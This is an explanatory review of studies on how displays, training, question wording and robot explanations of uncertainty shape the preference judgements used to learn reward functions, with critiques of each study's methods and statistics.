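The groups differed only in what the screen showed once they began comparing clips. One group saw each clip's score and the rewards that made it up. Another saw both best possible scores and the opportunity cost. The control group saw only the clips. Everyone answered "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to base their answers on the figures.

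In the corridor, the score group would see total scores of −3 for clip A (towards the goal) and 0 for clip B (three coins). The regret group would see the best possible score given each clip's moves, 45 for A and 42 for B, and the opportunity cost, 0 for A and 3 for B. All these figures are accurate, but a participant who picks the clip with the better figure would choose B in the score group and A in the regret group.

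Figures in the regret display could also favor different clips, because the clips in most of the real pairs started in different places. For example, one clip might start in a state worth 48 and waste 2, while another starts in a state worth 45 and wastes nothing. The first has the higher best possible score, 46 against 45, but also the higher opportunity cost. Someone in the regret group could have based their preference on either figure.

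The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed answers from 39 who saw partial returns, 43 who saw regret and 42 who saw neither. Each person labelled 35 to 50 pairs. The researchers excluded people on the same grounds as in the earlier delivery study. They then lost the excluded data through a data management error and can't say how many people they removed. If one display had confused more people than the other, these exclusions would have hidden the difference.

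### How far the answers moved

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how well the answers fit each preference model in two ways. They calculated the average penalty per answer, using the rewards they had taught participants and a multiplier that allows for how consistently people choose. They also calculated the share of answers that matched a strict rule, such as always choosing the clip with the higher partial return. Each display brought people's answers significantly closer to the matching preference model on both measures (p < 0.01).

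| Strict rule | Matching answers, control group | Matching answers, group that saw the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the higher partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Choose the lower regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |

When no figures were displayed, people's preferences were closer to regret than to partial return, as in the earlier study, so displaying partial return had to shift their answers further. It seems to have done this by making people consider the future less. In the researchers' plots, the change in state value clearly influenced the answers of the control and regret groups, but it had much less influence on people who saw partial returns, even though they had also seen the best possible scores while practising. About a quarter of the answers in each group shown a figure still didn't match it.

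Some of the change may come from the clips rather than the displays. The researchers collected answers in two stages, and the second stage used only pairs in which one clip ends early. These pairs make up 21% of the control group's answers (375 of 1,793), but 46% of the partial return group's (1,173 of 2,532) and 41% of the regret group's (1,030 of 2,531). They are usually easy to judge, because one van has just gained or lost 50 points and both formulas tend to favour the same clip. The analysis also dropped anyone who ever preferred the clip with the sheep.

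If the percentages in the table cover both stages, we can calculate the most that this imbalance could explain. Suppose every answer to an early-ending pair matched the rule. Giving the control group the same mix of pairs as the partial return group would then raise its 48.6% to about 65%, and giving it the regret group's mix would raise its 55.9% to about 67%. The displays would still account for roughly 10 and 9 percentage points. They do have an effect, then, but it may be much smaller than the differences in the table.

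### What an algorithm learned from the answers

To test whether the answers had become more useful, the researchers split each group's data into equal parts, learned a reward function from each part, and scored the resulting driving as in the earlier delivery study. They counted driving as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9, where 1 is the best possible score.

When the algorithm used the partial return model, answers from people who had seen partial returns led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's answers, except with the largest amount of data, where the two were equal. The regret display gave a similar advantage with the regret model. The researchers judged these results from the curves and didn't test them for significance.

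The uneven mix of clips matters more here because the partial return model needs early-ending pairs to learn well, as Knox and colleagues' data showed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly sampled 1,793 answers from each group, which equalised the amount of data but not the mix. The group that saw partial returns still had about twice the share of early-ending pairs, so it would probably have had some advantage even without the display. The regret result is easier to trust because the regret model doesn't need such pairs.

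### Teaching the rule instead of showing the figure

The researchers call this experiment a proof of concept because real systems don't have the true reward function. They then tested changes that don't put figures beside the clips. They trained people to work out a figure themselves, moved trained people to a new game, and reworded the question. Each experiment had 10 people per group, except the first rewording experiment, which had 9. All groups in an experiment judged the same set of pairs, so the mix of pairs didn't differ between groups.

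| Change | Target model | Answers matching the target, control | Answers matching the target, changed group | Significantly better fit? | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No | Better |
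| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes | Better |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No | Better |
| New question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | No | Better |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | No | Mixed |

"Fit" here is the average penalty under the target model. The tests compare answers about the same clips and treat each answer as independent, but each group's 500 or so answers came from only nine or ten people, so one person with an unusual approach supplies about a tenth of the data. This is unlikely to explain the differences of more than 20 points, but it makes the smaller ones much less certain. Repeating Fisher's exact test with the published percentages for regret training in the same game gives a p-value of about 0.02, not the published 0.0025.

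The training went as follows:

1. Participants learned to calculate one figure and practised on three clips. The partial return group calculated the "score so far". The regret group calculated the "biggest possible final score", which adds the most that the van could still earn.
2. They compared six pairs of clips without guidance.
3. The tutorial told them to choose the clip with the higher figure and showed them a worked example. They compared six more pairs and got feedback on each answer.
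4. The tutorial warned them against other reasons for choosing. For example, the partial return group had to ignore whether the van might score more later. They then compared a last six pairs with feedback.

The regret group could leave out the value of the starting state because both clips in a pair now started in the same place. In the main queries, nobody saw a number or got feedback. The trained groups had to say which path had the highest score so far, or the highest possible final score. Only the control group was still asked, "Which path do you prefer?"

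A question about the highest score has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the person wants. When the researchers later asked how often people agreed with the rule, the partial return group averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), and the regret group averaged 6.3. The partial return group apparently gave many answers they didn't agree with.

Those answers were also less useful to the algorithm. After partial return training, people followed the partial return model much more closely, but the rewards learned from their answers often led to poor driving. The researchers blame the clips, which used mostly random moves to imitate ordinary data collection. As a result, only 72 of the 500 pairs had a clip that ended early. When the researchers added 50 artificial answers about pairs where one van reaches the destination, near-optimal driving became more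 common for every group. This supports their explanation, though the artificial answers were based on the true rewards and followed the partial return model.

The partial return model learned good driving from the group trained on regret, even though that group's answers violated the model's assumption. The researchers suggest that the model was learning each move's advantage and treating it as a reward, which can still produce good driving. They haven't tested this, but it would explain why people who followed the "wrong" rule gave more useful answers. The researchers also conclude that all the training experiments led to better rewards, but they overlook the failure after partial return training.

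### Moving trained people to a new game

In practice, a company would have to train people on a task with known rewards and then ask them about a task whose rewards it doesn't know. To imitate this, the researchers gave participants the same training in the delivery game and then introduced a game in which a spaceship travels to Earth. An ordinary move in the new game subtracts 5, a move through asteroids subtracts 15, and a gold nugget adds 3. Participants learned these rewards before comparing clips.

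Partial return training carried over to the new game, but regret training didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired from learning to calculate regret and then learning another game. In a survey, the regret group found it harder to stay focused than the partial return group, averaging 2.4 compared with 1.2 on a seven-point scale where 1 means very easy. The regret group also rated themselves worse at calculating the figure they had learned (4.6 compared with 6.0, where 7 means very good). Both differences were significant, and the researchers found no such differences among people who stayed in the delivery game.

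The evidence for fatigue is weak, though, since 2.4 is near the "very easy" end of the scale. Difficulty with the calculation seems more likely. A person can find a partial return by adding up the rewards from three moves, but to find the best possible final score they must also work out the best route from where the clip ends, on a map they have only just learned to read. Low motivation doesn't seem to have been the problem, because the regret group agreed with their rule more than the partial return group did (6.6 compared with 4.8).

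There was also less room for improvement, because 73% of the control group's answers already matched regret. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since untrained people's answers already come close to matching it without any calculation.

Regret training still led to better learned rewards in the new game, although the trained group's answers fitted the regret model no better than the control group's. The researchers count this as a success. But if people weren't following the model more closely, something else must have improved the rewards. It may have been chance, since each group had ten people and there was no significance test.

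### Changing only the question

Rewording the question takes much less effort than training people. The researchers proposed several wordings and voted on which to use. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" They asked a second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by partial return, and a third group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret.

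Asking about immediate outcomes moved people moderately towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making had no significant effect (p = 0.685), perhaps because people were already judging the van's decisions. People kept considering the state values whichever question they answered, so changing the question's wording influenced them less than showing a number beside the clip or giving a long tutorial. The researchers discarded 33 of 60 participants who didn't understand the game well enough. They stopped at nine per group because they couldn't find a tenth for the regret question soon enough to be sure the pool of available people hadn't changed.

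Another experiment added tunnels to the map. A van that enters one comes out of a randomly chosen tunnel, at no extra cost. Entering is worth the risk when the van is far from the destination, but not when it is close. A van can therefore make a good decision and end up somewhere bad, so regret and change in expected return no longer match.

The decision-making question was again meant to encourage people to judge by regret. Another group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to get them to consider where the van ended up. Neither question produced a significant shift in the intended direction. The "start with" question instead moved people significantly towards regret, and the decision-making question slightly reduced how often answers matched regret.

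One possible reason is that "start with" makes people imagine committing to a path before they know how the tunnel turns out. The result could also be a fluke, because the researchers compared several pairs of groups and each group had only ten people. Either way, designers can't assume a question will have the effect its wording suggests, and would need to test it on people whose goals they know.

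### What counts as a better answer

In the main experiment, the researchers taught people a reward function, then used the same function to calculate the figures on the screen and to judge the driving. A participant who had forgotten every reward could still have given excellent answers by copying the display. The experiment shows that figures can move people towards a preference model, but it can't show that the figures helped people express a goal of their own, because participants were given the goal.

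Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge this, since they aim only to change how people express their preferences. They also argue that their work would be useful even with a perfect description of how people choose, because people's natural way of choosing might be hard to learn from. Asking for another kind of answer could allow a simpler algorithm, or one that needs fewer answers.

They also suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different models. People judging by partial return would say that winning the lottery is better than losing it, while people judging by regret would say that buying the ticket was a mistake. An algorithm could learn from both sets if each were labeled with the rule people had followed. This is a good argument for telling people exactly what they are judging, but a weaker one for showing them a number, because the number also gives them the answer.

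Another worry is that the displays and training may simply have taught people the rewards better. The researchers reply in an appendix that everyone whose answers they used had passed a comprehension test. They add that if one group had only learned the rewards better, both preference models should have fitted that group's answers better than the other groups' answers. Instead, each model best fitted the answers of the people the researchers had tried to steer toward it.

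This reply rules out better knowledge of the rewards as the whole explanation, but some training results suggest it played a part. The partial return model fitted the answers of people trained on regret better than it fitted the control group's, even though the training had taught them a competing rule. Only 1 of the 11 people trained on regret was removed for poor understanding or inattention, compared with 9 of 19 in the control group. With so few people, that could be luck, but practice at finding the best route could easily improve someone's understanding of the game. The researchers accept that the two effects may be mixed and expect better knowledge to contribute little.

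Neither point addresses copying. To see why copying matters, suppose the corridor display uses the reward model that wrongly values each coin at 3, which makes the detour look best. The opportunity cost is then 3 for clip A and 0 for clip B, the reverse of the correct figures. A participant who understands the corridor and compares the clips herself will still choose A, while one who follows the display will choose B. In the published experiment, both participants would have chosen A and looked equally competent.

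Researchers could separate them by teaching everyone the correct rewards and showing some people figures based on wrong ones. The share of people who followed the wrong figures would show how far the display had replaced their own judgement. The same situation would arise unintentionally whenever a system that learns from preferences displayed wrong figures.

### Five volunteers and a robot at a window

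A small study suggests that people don't always go along with a displayed total. *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses people's preferences to learn a correction to a rough reward that a designer writes in advance, such as the distance between a robot's hand and an object. The experiments mainly used simulated answers, but five volunteers also helped train a simulated robot arm to open a window.

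The volunteers saw two animated clips side by side, with each clip's cumulative reward above it, and pressed an arrow key to choose one. They answered 400 queries in total, in batches of 20 as training went on. Cao and colleagues asked them to avoid ties and offered the totals as a reference when they couldn't decide. An early version of the paper illustrates some of the comparisons and reports that most people tended to prefer the clip with the lower total in comparisons like these. Cao and colleagues argue from this that showing the totals was reasonable, since people don't rely on them alone.

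A person's preference could easily differ from the total score here. The simulator's reward for this task combines how far the window has opened with how close the hand is to the handle, and it is low if either part is low. If the hand is on the handle but the window is still shut, the robot earns a little over 1 point out of 10 at each step. If the window is fully open but the hand is as far from the handle as it was at the start, the robot earns about 1. Someone who wants the window open would prefer the second, even though its total is slightly lower. The volunteers may have had quite different reasons, but a scoring rule designed to guide a robot through a task needn't rank clips as a viewer would.

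The robot study compared two learning algorithms, not people with and without totals, so the difference between its volunteers and the delivery participants doesn't show that people can ignore a number when they disagree with it. The remark about volunteers choosing lower totals describes a type of comparison, not all 400 answers, so they could have followed the totals in most of the other queries. In that type of comparison, they might have chosen the lower total even more often if the screen hadn't shown the totals. Detecting such an influence requires a second group that judges the same clips without the figures, like the control group in the delivery game.

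The totals also had different meanings in the two studies. The researchers had told the delivery participants that the score was the goal and tested them on it, so disagreeing with it would have meant getting the task wrong. The robot's volunteers could see whether the window was opening and had their own idea of a good attempt, so the total was just one more piece of evidence, which the researchers had presented as a tiebreaker. People may well follow a figure that defines their task and overrule one that conflicts with what they see, but the studies also differ in their clips, instructions and number of participants, and any of these could have caused the different results.

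## Telling people what the agent is unsure about

A score or regret figure beside each clip shows the viewer which clip the system rates higher. A robot can instead tell people which part of the task it hasn't learned and let them compare the clips themselves, as in Merker and colleagues' *Asking Smarter Questions*. Their simulated robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. A feature is anything the robot can measure about a clip, such as its distance to the laptop or how upright the mug is. Before a set of queries, the screen might tell participants that the robot is uncertain about how to handle its distance to the laptop and ask them to focus on that feature.

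The message also asks people to set their other reasons aside, and those reasons may be part of what they want.

### Finding the gap and choosing a question

In Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot first learns from a person's demonstrations of a task. People who have to control several things at once usually control some less carefully, so the method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations to find the neglected ones. If a mug is upright every time but passes a laptop at many different distances, the person was probably controlling the mug's tilt and not its distance from the laptop. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the method compares each feature's spread with the spreads produced by simulated demonstrators, only some of whom were controlling that feature.

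A wide spread can also mean the person doesn't care about the laptop. The robot can't tell which it is from the demonstrations, so it has to ask.

A language model filters out features that have nothing to do with the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, it judges each feature ten times and the majority decides. The robot then has three groups of features, and it starts with a different belief (a prior) about the weights in each group:

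| Group | Best guess for the weight | Confidence in that guess |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | The estimate from the demonstrations | As high as the demonstrations justify |
| Underspecified | 0 | None, so any allowed weight is equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | 0 | High, but lower if the language model's ten verdicts disagreed |

The system also requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1, so a large weight on one feature limits how large the others can be.

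To choose a query, the robot looks for the pair of clips with the highest information gain, which is how much it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights $w$:

$$I(w;q)=H(w)-\mathbb{E}_q\big[H(w\mid q)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the person's answer and $H$ is entropy in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Suppose the robot considers two weights for distance from the laptop equally likely: 0.6, for a person who wants the mug kept away, and −0.6, for one who wants it close. If the clips score 6 and 1 for distance, the first person would choose the farther clip 95% of the time and the second only 5%. Either answer would leave the robot 95% sure which kind of person it is dealing with, a gain of 0.72 bits. If the distance scores differed by only 1, the gain would be 0.06 bits, and if they were equal it would be zero. Since the robot is most uncertain about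 the underspecified features, it tends to pick clips that differ on them.

### How an instruction can reverse a choice

To predict the answer, the robot uses the Bradley-Terry formula with an attention weight $\beta$ for each feature:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\sum_l \beta_l w_l\phi_l(A)}}{e^{\sum_l \beta_l w_l\phi_l(A)}+e^{\sum_l \beta_l w_l\phi_l(B)}}$$

In this formula, $\phi_l(A)$ is clip A's score on feature $l$, $w_l$ is how much the person values that feature, and $\beta_l$ is how much attention they pay to it. Every feature has the same attention weight when there is no explanation, and an explanation sets that weight to 0 for all features except the underspecified ones.

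Suppose a woman gives distance from the laptop a weight of 0.6 and an upright mug a weight of 0.8. She compares these clips:

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance score | 6 | 1 |
| Uprightness score | 1 | 6 |
| Total using both features | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Total using distance only | 3.6 | 0.6 |

If both attention weights are 1, she chooses clip B 73% of the time. If the robot asks her to focus on distance and she ignores the tilt completely, she chooses clip A 95% of the time. Her goals are the same in both cases. An algorithm that accounts for her ignoring the tilt can correctly take her choice of A as evidence that she wants the mug kept away from the laptop.

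But she might read the message and still choose B, because a spill worries her more. The algorithm has set the attention weight for uprightness to 0, so it can only explain her choice by distance. Of the two possible weights above, −0.6 makes a vote for B about 20 times as likely as 0.6 does. The robot would infer that she wants the mug close to the laptop, and nothing in its prior for that feature would count against this. The method therefore depends on people following the message, because someone who still weighs every feature can teach the robot the opposite of what she wants.

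### Simulated people gained little from explanations

Merker and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people, using the coffee task and another in which the arm carries a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. Each task had four features that mattered and four that didn't. Each simulated person gave ten demonstrations, neglecting one or two of the important features, and then answered queries.

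The informed prior, which treats the three groups differently, recovered more reward than the standard method, which trusts the demonstrations on every feature. It recovered 13.0% more after five queries and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove task.

Adding explanations to the informed prior had much less effect. When the demonstrations had neglected two features, the results were about the same with and without explanations. When they had neglected one, performance with explanations peaked after a few queries and then declined. Adding explanations to the standard method eventually made it perform worse than it did without them.

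One reason is that the simulated people's answers already took all the features into account without an explanation, so an explanation could only remove information.

The limit on the weights caused the later decline. As the robot learns that the laptop matters, the weight on distance grows and the other weights have to shrink. If the weight on distance reaches 0.9, the weight on uprightness can be at most 0.44, and the robot scores clip A at 5.8 and clip B at 3.5, although the woman prefers B. More answers about distance alone won't fix this, because they don't show how much she minds a tilted mug.

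Real people could cause the algorithm to overestimate the weight just by choosing carefully, because it estimates a weight's size partly from how consistent their choices are. Someone who compares only distances may pick the clip with the greater distance almost every time, even when the difference is small, and the algorithm will treat that consistency as a strong preference about laptops.

### Twelve people with a goal to follow

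Each of the 12 participants in the user study tried four versions of the system, which used either the standard or the informed prior, with or without an explanation. With each version, they answered ten queries after demonstrations that neglected distance from the laptop and ten after demonstrations that neglected distance from the person, for a total of 80 answers per participant.

Participants were told in advance that the robot's goal was to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. They also watched three example clips chosen using the true reward. They gave no demonstrations, because a simulated demonstrator had already made the mistakes. The explanation always named the right feature.

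Explanations significantly improved the reward that the robot had recovered after ten queries (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001). Because every participant tried every version, this F-value means that the average gain was about 2.4 times its standard deviation across participants, so the result probably improved for nearly everyone. The informed prior also helped (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001), and combining the two improved the result by more than the sum of their separate gains (F(1,11) = 15.33, p = 0.002). Explanations alone and the informed prior alone did about equally well.

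Every participant started from the same simulated demonstrations, generated with a single random seed, so the result is better evidence of what would happen with other people than with other mistakes in teaching. The study also stopped at ten queries, so it can't rule out a later decline like the one in the simulations.

The assigned goal matters even more here. The published instructions list the four objectives but not how much each one counts. Without an explanation, a participant had to decide how much extra distance would make up for a tilted mug, but with one she could just pick the clip that was farther from the laptop, because staying away from it was already in the instructions. The explanation gave an open comparison a correct answer, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training did, so the better rewards mainly show that people can reliably follow such an instruction.

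Participants' ratings were mostly favourable:

| Measure | Effect of the explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of choosing between clips | Higher | 0.002 |
| Understanding of what the queries were for | Higher | 0.026 |
| "Expression" | No significant change | 0.113 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | About 25 without, 17 with | 0.002 |
| Ranking of the four versions | No significant preference | 0.231 |

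The "expression" scale has a misleading name. Its two statements are about whether the queries covered important parts of the task and whether they were wasted on things that didn't matter, not whether participants could convey what they wanted. The lower workload is also hard to interpret, since judging one feature is easier than judging four whether or not the other three matter.

One participant found it "definitely easier to teach the robot" after learning what it was unsure about, but some felt they had given something up. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another said they had "liked balancing" the features themselves. Merker and colleagues see a trade-off and suggest widening people's attention again as the robot learns. Anyone who kept balancing the features after seeing the explanation would also have broken the assumption behind the zero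 attention weights, but the paper doesn't report how often participants did this.

### Did the message or the weights make the difference?

In the method as published, the explanation changes what people read and also sets the attention weights that the algorithm uses to interpret their answers. Those weights affect which clips the robot shows next. The study with people didn't test these effects separately.

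*Robots That Know What to Ask*, the preceding study, did separate the message from the interpretation. Another 12 people physically guided a real robot arm to correct what it had learned. The robot asked for their help in three ways:

- **Unguided:** it asked them to show it how to move the mug.
- **Rollout:** it first carried out the movement it currently thought best.
- **Explanation:** it named the feature it was uncertain about and asked them to focus on it.

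Each participant gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features in every condition, for a total of 216. As in the later study, participants knew all four objectives.

Demonstrations given after an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test clips. Unguided demonstrations made it worse by 0.018, and demonstrations given after a rollout made it worse by 0.016. The conditions differed significantly (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001), but the changes were small.

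In that comparison, the algorithm used attention weights only for demonstrations that followed an explanation. The weights were based on the assumption that people had attended closely to the named feature and less to everything else. When Merker and colleagues removed the weights, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017, about as much as the unguided ones. When they applied the weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Most of the measured benefit seems to have come from how the algorithm weighted the demonstrations.

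Merker and colleagues argue that the weights are justified only after an explanation, because otherwise there isn't good reason to believe that people were focusing on that feature. After a rollout, participants often misidentified what the robot had failed to learn. This defence is reasonable, and it suggests that explanations help in a more modest way. They may not improve the person's demonstration, but they indicate which part of it the algorithm should rely on.

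The explanation changed what people demonstrated, but not always for the better. On average, they kept almost the same distance from the named object as in the other conditions, but they varied more from person to person on the other features. When the named feature was distance from the person, the spread in distance from the laptop was more than three times as wide as in the unguided condition. This was consistent with the instructions, which told participants to focus only on what the robot didn't understand. But a robot that assumed the demonstrations reflected all of people's preferences would learn that the laptop hardly mattered.

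Even the named feature became more variable, because people understood the message in two ways. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance, and moved closer than they otherwise would have. Others moved as far away as they could. A preference query avoids part of this problem by showing two distances to choose from, but people can still disagree about whether a robot that is already at a safe distance should move farther away.

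Explanations didn't significantly reduce workload here. Average workload scores were 25.6 with an explanation, 28.1 with no guidance and 28.3 after a rollout. Five people preferred the explanation, five the rollout and two no guidance. Some who liked the rollout said it gave them a specific movement to correct, unlike a feature's name.

### An uncertainty bar that any feedback could lower

Showing people an agent's uncertainty can also get them to give more feedback without making that feedback more useful. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues asked people to train an agent to play *Tetris*. In TAMER, a person watches the agent and presses one key to reward a move and another to punish it. The agent learns to predict these signals and makes the move with the highest predicted reward. Participants didn't compare clips,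 so the study tests the display's effect on a different kind of feedback.

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups and analysed the results of 51 of them. One group saw only the game. Another also saw bars showing how many lines the agent had cleared in each game so far. The third group saw bars showing how uncertain the agent was about each move. Everyone could train their agent as often as they liked for seven days.

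| Display | Feedback compared with the game-only group | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | – | 926.5 |
| Performance | 165% more (p = 0.034) | 1,241.8 (p = 0.267) |
| Uncertainty | 390% more (p = 0.016) | 645.1 (p = 0.24) |

People who saw the uncertainty bars gave by far the most feedback, but their agents cleared the fewest lines. The evidence on the amount of feedback is much stronger than the evidence on learning, where neither difference was significant. The p-values come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, and only the uncertainty group's increase in feedback would remain below 0.05. The extra feedback didn't clearly help the agents, but the results don't establish that the uncertainty display made them worse.

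The way the researchers calculated uncertainty suggests how the display could have misled people. They measured the distances from the current position to the three most similar positions that had already received feedback, then added them using weights of 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15, from nearest to farthest. If the distances are 10, 12 and 20, the uncertainty is 5.5 + 3.6 + 3 = 12.1. Once the trainer presses a key, the current position also has feedback, so the three distances become 0, 10 and 12, and the uncertainty falls to 4.8. It falls by the same amount whether the trainer rewarded or punished the move, and whether or not they were right.

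Li and colleagues suspected that some trainers were pressing keys to lower the bar. The uncertainty group did give feedback on a wider range of positions, including many with tall stacks in the middle of the board, where the researchers thought feedback would teach the agent little. In that group, trainers who gave more focused feedback had better agents.

In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) tested this idea with a simulation on the same data. They took the feedback from the game-only group and added random rewards and punishments to some of the moves that people had left unmarked. Adding them to 25% of those moves lowered the agents' final performance and average uncertainty to about the levels in the uncertainty group. Later in training, adding them to 50% matched that group's uncertainty levels better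 but made the agents play much worse than that group's. The simulation shows that careless key presses could explain the result, but not that people made them.

Trainers chose when and how much feedback to give, and the bar moved each time they gave it. The bar also didn't name anything about the move for them to judge. Merker and colleagues' message about the laptop did name a feature, and the number of queries was fixed, so participants had no reason to answer more often and no score to improve. Adding a live uncertainty meter to a preference system could again tempt people to answer carelessly. Li and colleagues conclude that asking for more feedback helps only if people don't feel forced to judge moves they have no strong opinion about.

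### When to narrow a person's attention

A message about the laptop supplies missing information when the person cares about the laptop but overlooked it, and when the two clips are otherwise much the same. If both clips had an uprightness score of 6, the woman would choose the one farther from the laptop 95% of the time, with or without the message. The equal scores cancel out, so the attention weight for uprightness would make no difference, and the robot would interpret her answer correctly even if she insisted on considering everything.

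Merker and colleagues' query selection doesn't ensure this. Once an explanation has set the other attention weights to 0, the information gain depends only on the underspecified features, so the robot could easily pick clips that also differ in other ways. Clips A and B would score as well as a pair in which both mugs stayed upright.

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) proposes choosing clips that show what the robot is unsure about without using words. In their example, a robot has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative query might show one clip in which the robot stacks the dishes correctly and another in which it carries them high and never stacks them. A viewer would reasonably think the robot is still unsure about stacking. A better query would show the robot stacking the dishes correctly in both clips but carrying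 them at different heights.

If the clips are too similar, the robot may learn almost nothing from the person's answer. Habibian and colleagues therefore score queries both on what the robot would learn and on what the queries would reveal to the person. In their simulations and studies with people, robots using this combined score learned as quickly as ones that considered only information gain, and people better understood what the robot had learned.

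Matched clips can't show how much distance a person would give up for a steadier mug. To learn that, the robot needs a query such as clip A against clip B, where the person has to weigh both features. Telling her to focus on the laptop suppresses that information. One sensible order would be to start with matched clips to establish whether she wants more distance, then show conflicting clips without telling her to ignore anything. Merker and colleagues leave open when to ask people to consider more features and whether changing the instructions partway through would make the task harder.

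The message could also name the uncertain feature but ask for an overall judgement. The algorithm would then have to give every feature its normal attention weight, and people would still know what to look out for. Merker and colleagues suggest asking people whether a feature matters to them before asking for demonstrations of it. That would help with people who varied their distance from the laptop because the distance didn't matter to them.

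Letting people choose which features to discuss would preserve even more information. *Asking Smarter Questions* cites *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), which has people describe their preferences for individual features and treats their choice of features as evidence of what matters to them. A robot that names the feature first loses some of that evidence, because a person who mentions the laptop may only be responding to the prompt.

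This loss matters most for features that the robot has wrongly dismissed. In the coffee task, the language model had to decide what a typical person would consider necessary, and a bowl on the table was one of the irrelevant objects. Suppose someone is eating from that bowl and doesn't want the mug to pass over it. The prior already pulls the bowl's weight towards 0, but her answers to ordinary queries could gradually correct it. After an explanation about the laptop, the bowl's attention weight is also 0, so no answer she gives can teach the robot to avoid the bowl.

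## Showing the system's own verdict before asking for a judgement

Merker and colleagues' message about the laptop directed participants to a feature, but they still had to decide which clip was better. A display of state values also shows which clip the system favours, and people who read it before choosing may anchor on that verdict. Showing regret influenced people's answers in the delivery game, but those figures were always correct. To measure the effect of a wrong verdict, researchers need tasks with known answers. In the most useful experiments, people labelled data or checked facts.

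### How a display gets into the reward model

Here is an invented illustration. By his own standards, a man rates clip A 1 higher than clip B, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives him a 73% chance of choosing A. The screen shows values that put A 3 lower than B. If he gives the display a weight of 0.3 and his own view a weight of 0.7, he acts on a difference of

$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-3)=-0.2$$

and his chance of choosing A falls to 45%.

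An algorithm that fits many answers like his will learn a difference of −0.2. Part of that difference comes from the system's own earlier estimate, but the data are only a list of As and Bs, so the algorithm treats the whole difference as human preference. The system's estimate also came from earlier answers, so those answers now count twice, once as training data and again through their effect on him.

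Asking more people doesn't help if they all see the same display. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, because the ones that favour A cancel the ones that favour B. Here everyone's error favours B, so a larger group just reports −0.2 more reliably. A majority of five people like this man would choose A 88% of the time without the display and 41% of the time with it. With the display, a majority of 101 people would choose A only about 16% of the time.

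The error can shrink over several rounds if the system updates the display. Suppose it shows the newly learned −0.2 to the next batch of people and fits the reward model only to their answers. The estimate rises to 0.64, and after a third batch it reaches 0.89. If the algorithm kept all the old answers, the estimate would be only about 0.4 by then. In the Themis example, the error never went away, because half of the answers followed whichever clip the display favoured. How long the error lasts therefore depends on whether people blend the figure with their own view or obey it.

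If researchers knew the weight, they could calculate and remove the display's influence. Subtracting 0.3 × (−3) from −0.2 gives 0.7, and dividing by 0.7 recovers the man's original difference of 1. Assuming a weight of 0.2 would instead give 0.5, and assuming 0.4 would give about 1.7. A single weight is also unlikely to suit everyone. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed tables of emissions data that an AI system had already labelled. Those with a favourable attitude to AI left more of the system's mistakes uncorrected. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also changed more labels that had been right. More than half of the reviewers hadn't answered the survey about attitudes, so this information might not be available for everyone whose judgement is sought.

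Moving towards a display is not always a mistake. If the man had overlooked a wall that the agent was about to hit, giving some weight to the −3 would improve his answer. The shift from 73% to 45% doesn't show whether such moves were mistakes or improvements.

### Labels from people who saw a prediction

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of seeing a prediction from the effect of seeing the reasons for it. Participants read a customer's profile, including age, education and occupation, and judged whether the person earned more than $80,000 a year. Census records supplied the correct answers. The participants' judgements trained a simple classifier, which selected the cases it was most uncertain about and was updated after each answer.

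The researchers analysed data from 36 people, 12 in each of three groups. One group saw only the profile. The second also saw the classifier's prediction, and the third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that had affected it most. Everyone labelled 20 cases for an early classifier that had started with two examples, and 20 for a later one that had learned from 200 correct answers.

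| Display | Correct labels, early | Agreed with classifier, early | Correct labels, late | Agreed with classifier, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 66.7% | 55.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Prediction | 62.1% | 58.3% | 58.8% | 55.8% |
| Prediction and explanation | 63.3% | 62.9% | 55.0% | 60.0% |

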